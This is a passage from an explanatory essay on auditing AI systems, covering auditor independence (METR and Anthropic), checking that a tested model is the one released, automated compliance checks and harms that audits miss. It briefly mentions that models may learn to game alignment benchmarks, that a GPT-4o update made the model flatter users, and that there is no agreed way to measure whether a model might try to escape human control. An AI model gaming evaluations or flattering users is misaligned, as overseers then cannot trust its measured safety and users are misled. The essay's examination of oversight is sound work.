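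The Carnegie report also says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Without good evaluators, companies would be trusted without anyone verifying their claims. The law also has the same weakness as a management standard, because a company can comply by making modest promises and keeping them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts that outsiders have much to verify yet, because companies do not usually make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is no agreed method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment benchmarks may have learned to game them.

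Cotra's objection is strongest where a company says only that a risk is "low", because an auditor has nothing to compare that claim with. A company could instead state in advance which observations would show that the risk was higher, as a safety case should. But if each company chose its own observations and methods, outsiders would still struggle to compare companies.

### Independence and payment

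An auditor's access is of little use if the auditor has reason to please the company. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies.

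*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them.

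METR has published findings that Anthropic cannot have welcomed, which weakens the suspicion that METR tells the company what it wants to hear. This does not answer the objection about power, because even an honest reviewer may lose access after its most damaging finding if that access depends on the company's goodwill. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

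Auditors who depend on clients' fees have a more familiar conflict of interest. An employer in New York chooses the firm that audits its hiring software and can choose another next year. For the medicine assistant, the health authority could pick the auditor and charge the maker a fixed fee, whatever the result. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

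Strict rules on personal ties would also reduce the number of qualified auditors, since people who understand these models well often move between companies, charities and government. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A more practical rule might require auditors to disclose their ties and wait a year or two before taking a job with a company they have audited.

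### Whether the tested system is the released one

An auditor who tests the medicine assistant in June needs to know that the public gets the same system in July. One way to check is to record a digital fingerprint of the tested model file, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anything in the file changes. If the file on the maker's servers has the same fingerprint, the model is the same.

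The fingerprint of a model does not cover its instructions, the database of leaflets or the filter for symptoms. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, says in the EconoTimes article that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The auditor therefore needs a fingerprint for every part of the configured system, and access to the servers to check the fingerprints.

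An auditor can also test the released assistant without telling the maker, by asking dose questions from ordinary accounts. If the public version gave an excessive dose 1 time in 100, about 300 random questions would have a 95% chance of producing at least one excessive dose. A system exactly at the tolerance of 1 in 1,000 would also produce at least one in about 26% of such tests, so a single failure would be a reason to ask more questions before accusing the maker.

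Neither method helps much with models that only the company's staff can use. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received direct access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records to know which model produced each score.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but it exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider planned and documented them before the original assessment. An auditor should read that plan closely. If the medicine assistant's plan allowed "improvements in tone", the provider could make the assistant far more reassuring without another assessment.

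### Automating the checks

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that most companies treat compliance as paperwork, so when an auditor asks for proof, "the evidence is six months old". They propose writing each requirement in a format computers can read and checking it automatically whenever a company trains a model. The format, OSCAL, comes from NIST, and American government programmes already use it for the security of cloud services. Each requirement specifies the quantity to measure, the limit and the reason for it, and can make the software halt training if the model fails. The software also records fingerprints of the data and the finished model. The lead author's company makes this software, though anyone can inspect its code.

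Cilla Ugarte and colleagues used a credit-scoring model and 1,000 loan records in one of their two trials. The software ran three checks on the records before training and two on the trained model. One check failed because the records' impact ratio by age was 0.286, below the chosen limit of 0.50. The developers then reweighted the records to treat women and men more equally, and the difference between the model's approval rates for them fell to 1.2 percentage points. The reweighting did not address age, which the researchers leave for a later round, before the system goes on the market.

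Such checks can miss problems like those in the results for gender. The impact ratio is 0.818 in the results table, which passes the limit of 0.80, but 0.787 in the text, which would fail. The lower figure comes from "positive" rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which are the shares labelled as bad credit risks in this widely used set of German loan records. The calculation therefore appears to treat a bad credit rating as the outcome applicants want. With the shares labelled as good risks, the ratio would be about 0.90.

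Software can check that a file has the right format and that one number is larger than another, but someone who understands lending has to notice when the number measures the wrong outcome. A person also has to judge whether the company has a good reason for each limit, for example for accepting 0.50 for age when the usual figure is 0.80, because software can only check that a reason was entered.

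Automation would still improve the dose test, which the maker of the medicine assistant has to repeat after every update. Software could record the results before anyone could alter them, and an auditor could spend less time collecting documents and more time questioning the choice of tests. The software would not find the injuries from delayed care, because nobody wrote a requirement about them.

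### When measured criteria displace other harms

Critics object that this kind of auditing misses such harms and may also lead companies to shift money and attention to what auditors check, away from everything else. The maker of the medicine assistant, for example, might hire three more engineers to improve its dose answers while nobody studies delayed care.

The evidence that audits cause companies to neglect unmeasured harms is suggestive. New York's audits omit age, and the credit-scoring developers reduced the gap between women and men before doing anything about age, but employers and developers might have neglected age anyway. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is a better example, because OpenAI let favourable measurements outweigh its expert testers' doubts. To show that audits cause neglect in general, researchers would have to compare companies' work on unmeasured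 harms before and after an audit requirement, preferably with a control group.

Audits should keep these measurements, because an employer that stopped calculating impact ratios would have no particular reason to start studying what happens to rejected applicants. But each audit should also set aside some days to look for harms that the criteria do not mention, and the auditor should be free to publish what it finds even when the system passes. The medicine assistant's auditor could spend those days in an emergency department, asking doctors which patients had arrived too late and what had persuaded them to wait.
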